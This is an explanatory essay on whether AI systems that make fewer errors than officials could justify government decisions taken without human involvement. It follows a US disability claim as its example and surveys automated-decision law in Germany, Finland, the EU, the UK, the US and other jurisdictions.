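# Whether highly reliable AI could justify consequential government decisions made without human involvement

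## What it means for an authority to decide without a human

Tax offices, benefits agencies and immigration services are administrative authorities, which are public bodies other than courts that apply the law to individual people. They do this millions of times a year. Their officials already use a lot of software, and in a few programmes the software issues the decision itself. Scholars of law, philosophy and public administration have not settled whether a state could rightly let an AI system decide such cases alone if it made fewer mistakes than trained officials.

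### A disability claim from application to appeal

Suppose a warehouse worker in the United States injures her back, stops working and applies to the Social Security Administration, the federal agency that pays disability benefits. More than 2.1 million people turned to the agency's disability programmes in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (Ortis, 2026), a letter from the agency's chief of disability adjudication.

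Staff at a local field office first check the conditions unrelated to her health, such as her work record. The file then goes to an office run by her state, where a disability examiner collects medical evidence and applies a five-step test, which the agency set out in slides for the National Academies' workshop *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026). First, the examiner checks whether she earns $1,690 a month or more, the 2026 limit for people who are not blind. If she does, the claim fails. Second, the examiner checks whether she has a severe impairment that has lasted or should last at least a year, or that will probably end in death. Third, the examiner compares her impairment with an official list of disabling conditions and approves the claim if it matches an entry or equals one in severity. If it doesn't, the examiner goes on to the fourth step and considers whether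 she can still do her former work. If she can't, the fifth step is to decide whether she could adjust to other work, given her age, education and experience. The last two steps depend on her "residual functional capacity", the most she can still do in a work setting despite her limitations.

Software could easily take over the first step where wage records are complete, since it only has to compare a sum with a fixed limit. The later steps depend on medical files that can exceed 1,000 pages, most of it free text, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). Software already helps with these steps. A program called IMAGEN organises the medical evidence for some examiners, and a predictive model selects claims that are very likely to succeed for quick determination. Under the federal rule on quick determinations (reproduced by J. J. Keller), a designated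 examiner decides each of these claims and in most cases chooses whether to consult a doctor. To remove that examiner, the agency would have to count a high score as an approval. It would then also lose a check on the facts, because a high score means that staff expect to verify the claim easily, not that they have verified it.

The agency has already removed one person from the process for some claims, though it did not replace that person with a machine. Ordinarily, only a medical or psychological consultant may sign the medical assessment, under the manual of the Social Security Administration (2026). In January 2025, with more than 1.12 million initial claims waiting and too few consultants, the Social Security Administration's *Temporary Instructions* allowed experienced examiners to sign alone for two years. They may do so only for adults with claims based on physical impairments, and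 only when the decision is fully favourable. Ortis counts over 150,000 claims expedited in this way. The letter gives no error rate for them, so it does not show whether the decisions were accurate.

If the state office refuses the warehouse worker's claim, she generally has 60 days to appeal. The Social Security Administration's *Appeal A Decision* lists four levels of appeal: reconsideration, a hearing before an administrative law judge, the agency's Appeals Council, and a federal court. At reconsideration, someone who took no part in the first decision reviews the whole file and anything new she submits, according to SAMHSA's *The SSA Appeals Process*, a federal guide for applicants and case workers. The National Academy of Social Insurance estimates that 48 percent of appealed initial refusals end in approval. New evidence comes in, health gets worse, and people with strong cases may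 be likelier to appeal, so this figure doesn't measure the first examiners' error rate. It does mean that removing the human from the appeal could matter more than removing the human from the first decision.

An authority could have a human sign its decisions without allowing enough time to review them. Nevada planned to have generative AI draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals from hearing transcripts and documents, and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would then sign or revise the draft. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) quotes the aim of cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human would still formally decide, because a referee would sign every ruling, but five minutes is hardly enough to read the transcript of a contested hearing.

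### Human involvement before, during and after the decision

Refusing the warehouse worker's claim is a consequential decision because it has a legal effect on her. Decisions that affect people as seriously without changing anyone's legal rights are also consequential. So are approvals, because they create a right to be paid. Sorting applications is harder to classify. Between 2015 and 2020, the British Home Office used a tool that put visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials then scrutinised some levels more closely than others. The Home Office maintained that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them (Palmiotto, 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). That was fair as a description of who issued the visa or refusal, but it leaves largely open how much the sorting affected the result.

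A fully automated decision takes effect without any person having considered the individual case. People are always involved somewhere in the process. Legislators write the conditions for a benefit, and officials turn them into instructions. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) describes the human work behind machine learning, in which engineers choose the type of model, select and label its training data, adjust it when the results look wrong, and maintain it once it runs. If any of this counted as human involvement in the warehouse worker's case, no decision would be automated, and a right to a human decision would give her nothing. Huq therefore argues that the right requires a person to exercise judgement after the machine has classified the particular claimant.

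The UK data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), draws the line in the same place. Its draft guidance, *Meaningful human involvement*, says that designing and configuring a model is not enough by itself. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports the reasoning that design work comes before any real decision and so cannot directly influence a specific outcome. The second part of that reasoning is open to doubt, because whoever sets the score at which a system refuses a claim influences thousands of specific outcomes without knowing whose they are. A better reason for the line is that nobody at the design stage has looked at the warehouse worker's file.

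A person who looks at the file must also consider the case for the decision to count as more than automated. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, a decision is still fully automated if a clerk only types the data into a system, but not if an official weighs and interprets the result before applying it. Palmiotto adds, from European guidelines, that the official needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. An examiner who clicks "approve" on every result without reviewing it has not considered the case, even if the form has a name on it. Most real examples fall between this and careful review. The National Academy of Social Insurance warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and expects it to grow as staff stop testing a new tool and begin to rely on it.

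Human review, a person's examination of a machine's result, can happen before the decision takes effect or only on appeal. If it happens before, an official sees the warehouse worker's case whatever she does. If it happens only on appeal, she gets a refusal from a machine and reaches a person only if she understands the letter, meets the deadline and has the strength to go on. Many applicants who might eventually win drop out before reaching anyone. A decision reviewed only on appeal is still fully automated, because it took effect before a person looked at it.

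Some authorities let a system grant applications on its own but not refuse them. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa, the system issues the authorisation itself when its checks find nothing, and national officials handle every other application. Palmiotto reports that Norway's immigration directorate has automated family residence and citizenship applications in the same way. The American shortcut for disability examiners also follows this pattern. The only errors that can occur without human involvement are wrongful grants, because an official must still make or allow any refusal.

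### What the law leaves open and how the software works

In a bound decision, the law fixes the outcome once the facts are known. Under the earnings limit, for example, the warehouse worker's claim fails at the first step if she earns $1,800 a month, and no official may decide otherwise out of sympathy. In a discretionary decision, the law lets the authority choose between lawful outcomes. For example, if a statute provides that a tax office "may" waive a penalty for late filing, two officials can treat the same late taxpayer differently and both stay within the law.

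Disability claims show that a "bound" decision can still require difficult judgment. Everyone who meets the criteria is legally entitled to the benefit, so on paper the examiner has no choice about the outcome. But someone has to judge how long a person with a damaged back can stand or how much she can lift, and qualified people disagree. For many years, the share of claims that individual administrative law judges approved ranged from 10 to 90 percent, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance, though the Social Security Administration has since made them more consistent.

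The other distinction is between rule-based and learned systems. A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written out. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives Florida's ACCESS platform for public benefits as an example. Platforms of this type have typically failed because somebody coded a rule wrongly. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, was trained on historical child welfare records. Experts can inspect that model to see which variables raise a score. They cannot do this with a large language model, the kind of system behind most generative AI, and the explanation it gives for an answer may not match the process that produced it.

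Rule-based and learned systems can each be used for both bound and discretionary decisions. Deciding whether a 1,000-page file shows a listed condition is part of a bound decision, but no one has managed to reduce that task to a short set of rules. Conversely, a tax office could use its discretion over penalties to program a rule that waives every first penalty under $100. The discretion then moves to whoever wrote the rule. Rystrøm and colleagues trace this shift from case-by-case judgement into software through earlier research on digital government.

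A common proposal is to give routine cases to machines and the rest to people. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) write in *Germany*, a chapter on automated administrative decisions in that country, that technology lets civil servants concentrate on atypical cases and on work that needs judgement and empathy. But the atypical cases must first be identified, and if software does the sorting, an unusual case that looks routine never reaches an official.

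### Three forms of a right to a human decision

A right to a human decision is a claim to have a person, not a machine, decide one's case or have the final say in it. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of proposals for such a right, distinguishes three forms of it.

The mildest is a right to contest, under which the machine decides and the person affected can take the result to a human reviewer. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban argue for such a right, modelled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. For the warehouse worker, a machine would make the first decision and a human would reconsider it if the worker appealed. This mostly corrects errors that harm the person affected, since hardly anyone appeals against a benefit they should not have received.

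With a right to opt out, she could ask for a human examiner from the start. If the machine were more accurate, she would be accepting a higher risk of error, and perhaps a longer wait, without affecting anyone else's claim. The third form bars machines from a whole class of decisions. For example, a legislature might reserve all disability claims based on mental illness for human examiners. No claimant could then choose the machine, even if it would be better for her.

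Legal texts do not always make clear which form they create. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the effects are serious enough. Huq reads this as an opt-out, while Palmiotto reads it as a general prohibition with exceptions. All three forms also depend on being able to tell a human decision from a machine's, which is already difficult in the case of Nevada's referee. *The right to human decision* predicts that hybrids of the two will make this harder.

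### The reliability premise

The usual argument for letting a machine decide alone is that if an AI system makes fewer or less harmful errors than qualified officials on the same cases, the authority may leave those cases to it. The condition about errors is the reliability premise.

A system can make fewer errors than officials and still do more harm. Suppose that, out of 1,000 benefit claims, officials wrongly refuse 50 and wrongly grant 50, while a system wrongly refuses 70 and wrongly grants 10. The system makes 80 errors against the officials' 100, but it denies 20 more people an income they are legally entitled to. If a wrongful refusal does more than twice the harm of a wrongful grant, the system's errors do more harm overall. So even with a complete count of errors, someone must decide how bad each kind is before anyone can tell whether the premise holds. The premise also applies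 less to discretionary decisions, because two officials can choose differently without either making an error.

Whether the premise of high reliability holds for a particular system and kind of case is mostly a question of evidence, and the answer may well differ between earnings checks and asylum claims. What high reliability would justify is a moral and legal question, and writers disagree about it even when they agree about how well the machines perform. Huq accepts that machines can classify and predict with fewer errors than people, finds no general justification for a right to a human decision, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates this as a right to better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that the flaws of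 human officials don't show that machines would decide better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations that a lower error rate would not address.

People can therefore answer the two questions independently. A lawyer might think that no existing system is reliable enough to decide asylum claims, but that a sufficiently reliable one should decide them alone. A colleague might accept that software checks the earnings limit better than any clerk, but still want a person to sign the warehouse worker's refusal.

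## What existing law allows and forbids

Several countries already let authorities decide some kinds of cases without human involvement, but most of the laws that allow this reserve other cases for people. Hardly any of these restrictions depend on accuracy, so most would still serve their purpose if software made fewer errors than officials on the reserved cases. More often, they depend on whether a legislature has approved the automation or whether the person affected can reach an official afterwards.

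### Germany's rule for bound decisions

Germany introduced fully automated administrative decisions at the federal level in 2017. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows them only where a specific legal provision authorises automation for that type of decision and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". An authority has a margin of appreciation when it applies a vague standard and the courts largely defer to its view, as they do when examiners grade a state examination. Authorities have made little use of section 35a so far, the examples being broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registrations.

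No improvement in the software would remove the need for a legal provision. Even if a benefits agency showed that a program made half as many mistakes as its staff, it would still have to ask lawmakers for permission. One aim of section 35a was to have the legislature, rather than the administration, choose which procedures are suitable for automation.

The rule against automating discretionary decisions would also remain, because a low error rate doesn't qualify a machine to choose between two lawful outcomes. But an automated decision may be lawful when a statute gives an authority discretion on paper and the facts leave it only one lawful choice. Somebody still has to recognise that this is the case, which can take as much judgement as the decision itself.

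Some scholars argued in 2018 that section 35a should not cover decisions that depend on vague phrases such as "prevailing public interest", because algorithms could not handle them. These decisions are formally bound, since the courts fully review how the authority applies the phrase and so leave it no margin. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support for the narrower reading in the section's legislative history. The argument also relies on the limits of software at the time. A large language model can now apply a vague phrase to a file and draft reasons, so the objection now depends on how well it does this. A more reliable machine could therefore remove this limit.

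Section 155(4) of the German Tax Code lets tax offices assess tax "exclusively by automated means" unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. An official steps in if the office's risk management software flags the return, staff pick it for a random check, or the taxpayer asks for one in a special section of the form. Better software might flag fewer returns, but taxpayers could still ask for an official, and the office would still need random checks to find out how good the software is.

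When Germany added section 35a, it also required authorities that automate decisions to consider relevant details from the people involved that the automatic procedure would miss, such as a claimant's covering letter explaining why her wage record is wrong. Outside the tax system, the law does not specify how the authority should examine such details. A program that could read the letter properly might therefore satisfy much of this duty by itself.

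Better technology can also strengthen the case for procedural protection. Since 1976, German authorities have been able to skip a hearing when they issue decisions with the help of automatic equipment, and in some circumstances they may also leave out the reasons. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator who calls the exemption from giving reasons "dead law". They consider both exemptions out of date because software can now collect people's comments and produce reasons.

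Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 goes further than federal law and contains none of the restrictions in section 35a. Authorities must regularly check their decision-making algorithms for "appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness", and must offer advice, information and hearings by non-digital means. Of all the German rules, the Act comes closest to making permission depend on performance. But it sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require authorities to compare their algorithms with human officials, so an authority could comply without testing whether its algorithms are highly reliable.

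The accuracy of an automated decision may matter more after an authority has broken the rules. If a German authority automates a bound decision without the legal provision it needs, most scholars would treat the decision as unlawful but not void, according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, and a court might disregard the breach as a procedural error. German law generally does not let people overturn a decision for such an error if it clearly made no difference to the result. A correct automated refusal could therefore stand even though the authority had no right to automate it. If the decision called for discretion, the defect is more serious and may make the decision void.

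### Finland's exclusion of learned systems

Finland bars learned systems from making administrative decisions on their own, however accurate they are. In 2023 its parliament added general rules on automated decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act. According to *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025), an authority may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. The system must also be rule-based, so an authority may use a learned system only to assist an official.

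Mäntylä and colleagues contrast this with Germany, where the law does not rule out systems that learn from data. The difference is smaller in practice because German authorities mostly use deterministic algorithms, which follow fixed steps and always give the same result for the same inputs. It would matter mainly for a learned system that could, for example, judge medical evidence better than an examiner. A German legislature could authorise that system for a bound decision under the existing general rule, while Finland's parliament would first have to change Finland's rule.

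The Finnish law grew out of a dispute about responsibility. Finland's constitution makes each civil servant individually liable for official acts, but no civil servant is obviously responsible for an automated decision. The tax administration assigned liability to "process owners", and the Parliamentary Ombudsman objected. The immigration service proposed assigning it to the manager of the service. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee rejected that as merely formal and artificial, since a manager who has nothing to do with a decision can hardly be held responsible for it.

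Under the new rules, authorities must record who prepares and approves an automated process and who checks its quality. They must also document the process's rules clearly enough to prove that those rules are lawful and show how the authority has guarded against discrimination. Public employees who are not civil servants face the same criminal liability as civil servants when they do this work.

An authority using a learned system could meet the first of these duties by recording who trained, tested and approved it. The second duty is the obstacle, because a learned system has no list of written conditions to check against the statute, and better performance would not produce one. Finland has also accepted that people can take responsibility for a system without looking at each case, which weakens the claim that responsibility always requires an official to decide.

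Even when a Finnish authority uses a rule-based system, a person must normally handle any review of its own decision, with narrow exceptions in areas such as taxation. Someone in the position of the American warehouse worker could therefore be refused by a machine, but a person would usually reconsider the refusal. Finnish researchers also doubt that the law keeps discretion out of automated decisions as well as it appears to, because officials have to judge which cases need no individual consideration, and designers make further choices when they turn a statute into rules.

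### Sweden and Hungary

Sweden took a much simpler approach. Its Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 lists automated decisions alongside those made by one official or by several together. The provision does not distinguish rule-based from learned systems, and Mäntylä and colleagues report that growing interest in AI has led to only minor changes in Swedish administrative law. They regard Sweden and Finland as having similar legal cultures, but only Finland expressly bans automated decisions by learned systems, even accurate ones.

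Hungary allows an automated decision on an application if legislation provides for it, the authority has all the data when the person applies, the decision needs no deliberation, and nobody with opposing interests is involved. The authority then has 24 hours to decide, compared with eight days in a summary procedure and 60 in a full one. An applicant unhappy with the result has five days to ask for the full procedure. This remedy is generous because the applicant doesn't have to find an error first.

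The rule about opposing interests would matter even if software rarely made mistakes. If a neighbour objects to a building permit, both sides will want to answer each other's evidence, and a quick decision from the data on file would deny them that chance. The ban on deliberation is harder to interpret. Hungarian scholars cited by Mäntylä and colleagues take it to exclude artificial intelligence altogether, but this doesn't follow if deliberation means discretion, the choice between lawful outcomes. A machine-learning system can help establish the facts in a case where the law dictates the outcome, without exercising any discretion.

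### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR also applies in all these European countries, and it covers companies as well as authorities. It restricts solely automated decisions but allows one when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented to it.

Authorities mainly need the second exception, because a tax office doesn't assess people under a contract and can rarely treat their consent as free. Article 22 therefore stops an authority from automating consequential decisions on its own initiative, but lets the legislature permit this. The legislature doesn't have to show that the machine outperforms officials, and without an authorising law an authority cannot let even an excellent machine decide alone. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including health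 data, so automating the decision in a European version of the warehouse worker's claim would usually require a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that uses statistical methods to score how likely people are to repay a loan, and banks use the scores when deciding whether to lend. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it to refuse credit, even though the bank made the final lending decision. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which supports Palmiotto's reading over Huq's view that people only have a right to opt out.

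So an authority cannot always avoid Article 22 by putting an official at the end of the process. If examiners nearly always followed a disability score, a court could treat the score as the decision. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that one commentator worries this makes the law less certain, because it is easier to establish whether a human took part than how much the machine influenced them.

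The ruling also makes a more accurate score more likely to fall under the prohibition, because officials have more reason to follow it. An official who often departed from a poor score would be in a safer legal position than one who sensibly followed a good one. A legislature could solve this problem by authorising the automated decision.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data and privacy law. Its version would have replaced the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when such decisions were allowed. It would also have widened the contract exception, so that a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, criticised the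 proposal for moving away from a general ban.

The EU's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. The objection White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* was to a different change, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data. That change could still have affected automated decisions, because Article 22 protects people only when an organisation processes their personal data.

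National governments negotiate their common position in the Council of the EU. Their first compromise text removed the whole of the Commission's rewrite of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. By June, a draft mandate in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) had restored part of it. The draft restated the right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its preamble stated that the contract exception could apply even if a human could also take the decision.

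AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that governments were due to settle their position at the end of June, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time. Ambassadors failed to adopt a compromise on 7 October and agreed on one two weeks later, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The final position keeps the existing definition of personal data. White doesn't mention any change in it to the rules on automated decisions, so the June draft is the clearest sign of what governments want for Article 22.

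The European Parliament is moving more slowly. A joint draft from two of its committees would largely keep the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Parliament had not adopted a position when Rijo reported on 25 October, and negotiations with the Council could not begin until it did, so Article 22 still applied in its original form.

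Even if the contract exception becomes wider, authorities would gain little. A benefits agency acts under a statute, so it would still need a law that authorises automation. Under the June draft, organisations choosing between equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one. This test does not cover whether any of them decides better than a person.

### Explanation in France and individual judgment in Wisconsin

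In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council, which checks statutes against the constitution, conditionally upheld a law that let authorities base some individual decisions solely on an algorithm. An authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without human control and validation. It must also be able to explain intelligibly to the person affected how the algorithm worked in their case. Mäntylä and colleagues note that this emphasis on human control can make French law look quite restrictive.

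The condition on self-revision still allows machine learning. A system that kept adjusting itself as new claims arrived would break the condition if nobody approved the changes, but an authority could train a system, test it, approve it and then prevent any further change. The duty to explain is a bigger problem for large language models, because their own explanations can be wrong. A lower error rate would not solve this, but better methods for explaining how a model reached its result might. If they did, the French objection to such systems would be much weaker.

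In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentence that a judge had given Eric Loomis after seeing his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that he could not examine the tool's method, which the company kept secret, and that a score based on groups of offenders denied him an individual sentence. The court ruled that judges may consider the score along with other evidence but may not let it determine the sentence. It also required written warnings about the tool's limits.

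A better tool might make some of those warnings unnecessary, particularly those about whether anyone had tested it on the local population. It would not answer the objection that a judge should sentence Loomis for what he did and who he is, rather than for what similar people tend to do. That objection is weaker in many administrative cases. An agency that checks the warehouse worker's earnings is establishing a fact about her, not predicting her behaviour from other people's. *Loomis* was also a criminal case in which a person could lose their liberty, so it gives only indirect guidance on benefits or tax.

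### Permission with safeguards in the UK

The UK inherited Article 22 from EU law but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. For most personal data, the Act lets organisations make significant decisions by machine if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, so a British agency could more easily automate a decision based on earnings than one based on medical records, even if its software handled both equally well.

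These safeguards amount to a right to contest a decision, and they apply even if the machine almost never makes a mistake. But the Act does not require an organisation to show that its machine is as good as its staff before using it, so the UK's permission for automated decisions does not rest on the premise that the machine is reliable. Other duties, such as the general requirement to keep personal data accurate, still apply. The ICO's draft guidance on meaningful human involvement helps determine which decisions count as automated and so need the safeguards.

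### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many that authorities use to assess public benefit claims or asylum applications. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override a result, and stop the system. The Act generally excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so it covers the learned systems that Finland excludes more than the rule-based ones that Finland permits.

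The duty was due to apply from August 2026. A compromise text described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* moved the date for this group of systems to 2 December 2027, to allow for delays in technical standards and guidance. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave the amendments final approval in June 2026.

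The Act's oversight rules do not generally require an official to approve every decision. One person could monitor a system that handles thousands of claims, provided they had the means to notice problems and intervene. The amount of oversight required also depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. A very reliable system could arguably justify lighter supervision, but not the removal of supervision. Permission to make the decision without an official must come from elsewhere, such as a national law that meets the conditions of Article 22.

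### Federal guidance in the United States and plans in Australia

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, that sets minimum practices for federal agencies using "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Agencies must test these systems before use and monitor them afterwards. They must also provide human oversight and, where appropriate, a way for people to appeal and get a timely human review.

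This memorandum is among the instruments here that emphasize performance most directly, because it requires testing before use. It requires human review separately, so good test results alone do not remove the need for review. The memorandum instructs agencies but does not grant rights to claimants, so the warehouse worker could not win her appeal just by showing that the Social Security Administration had ignored it.

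Australia is still working out its rules. In 2026 the federal government began moving to regulate automated decisions, with the Attorney-General in charge, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, has proposed a separate Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, whose title suggests conditions on automation rather than a ban. Both follow Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients. Robodebt explains the demand for safeguards, but it can't show which ones a reliable system would need.

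### Why legality does not settle the question

These laws would treat the same system differently. If a learned system decided bound claims more accurately than officials, Finland would forbid its use, Bavaria could allow it with regular checks, and Sweden's general provision would apply no special rule to it. Local conditions may justify some of the difference. For example, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer say that many Germans deeply distrust the state with their personal information, and a legislature may reasonably take that into account. But it would be hard to argue that a claimant is owed a human decision in Finland and not in Sweden simply because the statutes differ.

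Legislatures also have aims unrelated to what claimants are owed. The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus mainly as a way to simplify rules and make Europe more competitive. Those are legitimate reasons to change a law, but they do not show that a person has no moral claim to a human decision. Finland's ban on learned systems reflects its own constitutional rules about the liability of civil servants, so another country could accept the ban as sound Finnish law and still see no reason to adopt it.

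The strongest pattern in the law is that people can usually have a human review their case after a machine has decided it. Many legal systems have kept this safeguard while allowing more automation, which suggests that legislators see some value in it. However, much of the agreement comes from a single source, Article 22, which EU countries share and the UK adapted for its own safeguards. Most of the drafters also had much weaker machines in mind and did not have to decide whether human review would still be worthwhile if it introduced more errors than it corrected.

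A few provisions would clearly outlast that change. Bremen's constitution of 1947 declares that "Man outranks technology and machines". This is a claim about the standing of people, so a low error rate could not refute it. But someone who accepts it would still have to explain why a correct decision by a machine puts technology above the person who receives it.

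## The argument that fewer errors are reason enough

A worker whom the state wrongly refuses a disability benefit loses the same income whether an official or a machine made the mistake. Several legal scholars therefore start from the number of such mistakes, and ask why a state that could reduce it should keep a less accurate process. Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in The Regulatory Review that if machines work better in the ways that matter, there is at least a prima facie case against any right to worse decisions by humans. Nobody states the whole argument in one place, but it can run as follows:

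1. The state owes people correct decisions on their cases.
2. On a given type of case, an AI system makes fewer or less harmful errors than officials do.
3. Having a person consider each case adds errors, delay or cost.
4. An authority that knows this and still insists on a person knowingly harms some claimants.

The authority should then let the system decide alone, unless it has some other reason strong enough to justify the harm.

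Suppose officials decide 100 of every 1,000 claims wrongly and an AI system would decide 60 wrongly. An agency with a million claims a year would then make 40,000 more mistakes a year by keeping its officials. It can't know in advance whose claims these will be, but it knows roughly how many. The agency's own decisions cause the harm, so it is doing more than failing to rescue people from someone else's wrongdoing.

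### How much accuracy the state owes

In a 2020 article, Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: that humans are more accurate across the whole population, that people have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons, that machines fail to give reasoned or individual consideration, and that automation has harmful effects beyond the individual case. Huq concludes that none supports a general right.

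Huq notes that the US Supreme Court has described legal process as a way to minimise the risk of wrong decisions. The Court has avoided giving each person a right to a correct result, even in death penalty cases, so people can claim only a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases. For tasks that either a person or a machine could do, Huq thinks the machine will often produce fewer false positives and fewer false negatives, so a right to accuracy gives people no claim to a human decision-maker. If a particular tool performs badly, Huq thinks the law should push the authority towards a better one, unless machine errors turn out to be harder to correct than human errors.

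This account of accuracy also weakens the argument for automation. If the state owes people an acceptably low risk of error rather than a correct decision, an agency whose officials already meet that standard has no duty to replace them with a more accurate AI. If agencies had to reduce errors whenever they could, any agency that could afford a second doctor's opinion on each claim, and didn't buy one, would be wronging its claimants.

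Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure due process requires by weighing the private interests at stake, the risk of error, and the burden on the government. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) expect automated decisions to pass this test easily if they reduce errors and cost less to run. They add that due process might one day even require automated decisions. The test supports allowing them much better than it supports requiring them, because it lets a government weigh its own costs against a gain in accuracy.

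Human rights law gives accuracy some weight apart from fair procedure. Langford's *Taming the Digital Leviathan* examines automation under both the right to social security and the right to a fair trial. A state that wrongly refuses the warehouse worker's claim may be denying her social security even if its procedure was fair, so it can't treat a high error rate as only an efficiency problem.

### Who gains and who loses

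A system that makes fewer errors will usually make some new ones. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 50 of 1,000 claimants and a system wrongly refuses 30, of whom officials would have approved 15. Switching to the system helps 35 people and hurts 15. Those 15 can say that the officials would have paid them, but if the agency keeps its officials, the other 35 can say the same about the system. As long as nobody can tell beforehand who will be in which group, switching lowers every claimant's risk.

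That reply fails if the losers have something in common. For example, the 15 might all have a rare illness that hardly appears in the training data, and the agency would then know whose risk it was raising. Huq takes unequal errors seriously but regards them as a problem of equity, which going back to officials doesn't solve. Several common measures of false positives cannot all be equal across groups at once, and less accurate officials can produce the same unequal pattern with more errors in total. But officials might instead make more mistakes and spread them more evenly. An agency would need to compare errors group by group to find out.

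Some guarantees also forbid the government from denying them to a few people in order to benefit many others. In *A Tale of Two Automated States*, Bello y Villarino (2023) imagines an education policy that would greatly improve results for 99.9 percent of students but provide no free schooling for the 0.1 percent in the remotest communities. If the constitution promises free education to everyone, the government may not adopt this policy, however large the average gain. Similarly, a benefits agency could not use a low overall error rate to excuse a system that fails everyone without digital wage records, though it could still use the system for everyone else.

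### Which officials to compare with

Coglianese and Lai say that an automated system need not be perfect, "just better than the status quo". That is a low standard in an agency that has lost staff and stopped training the rest. Bello y Villarino asks whether a system should have to outperform the average official, outperform the officials with the best records, or reduce expected errors as far as possible, and whether cost should count when performance is similar. The argument for automation doesn't settle which standard to use, and a system could easily make fewer errors than the average official but more than the best ones.

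For a decision about next month, the right comparison is with the agency's existing staff, because they are the officials a claimant would meet. Critics may fairly object that better-funded officials would also make fewer mistakes, but refusing to use a better machine does nothing to fund them. Existing staff are a poor guide to a permanent change, however, because an agency that has dismissed its examiners can't quickly get them back. Before dismissing them, it should at least ask what the same money would achieve if spent on examiners, doctors or better records.

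The machine's advantage may not last either. Coglianese and Lai warn that an algorithm becomes "brittle" when conditions change faster than its developers can retrain it, citing employment forecasts during the pandemic recession. They point out that human judgement also fails in unusual conditions, so the machine only has to cope better than people do. Bello y Villarino is stricter about systems that advise on policy, arguing that good results on old data should carry no legal weight and that a system should first prove reliable over several years of real use. The same reasoning applies equally to decisions on individual claims, but the requirement is hard to meet there, since an authority that replaced its model every few months would never have several years of results for the version it was using.

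### Decisions with no error rate to compare

Huq limits the discussion to decisions that authorities make in large numbers, that depend on predicting some fact, and for which plenty of past data exists. Machines should not decide where there is no sound measure of the thing to predict. Huq's example is the software some American school systems have used to evaluate teachers, which critics say lacks a well-defined measure of what a teacher contributes. Huq also excludes decisions with a moral component. Most public law serves several aims, and data about past cases can't show how to rank them.

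In 2020 these were partly limits of the software, because a predictive model needs a defined target. Large language models have removed much of that obstacle, since they can read a file and produce an argument for a result without being trained to predict a particular outcome. But the reliability premise still needs a target, because showing that a machine is right more often requires knowing what the right answer would have been.

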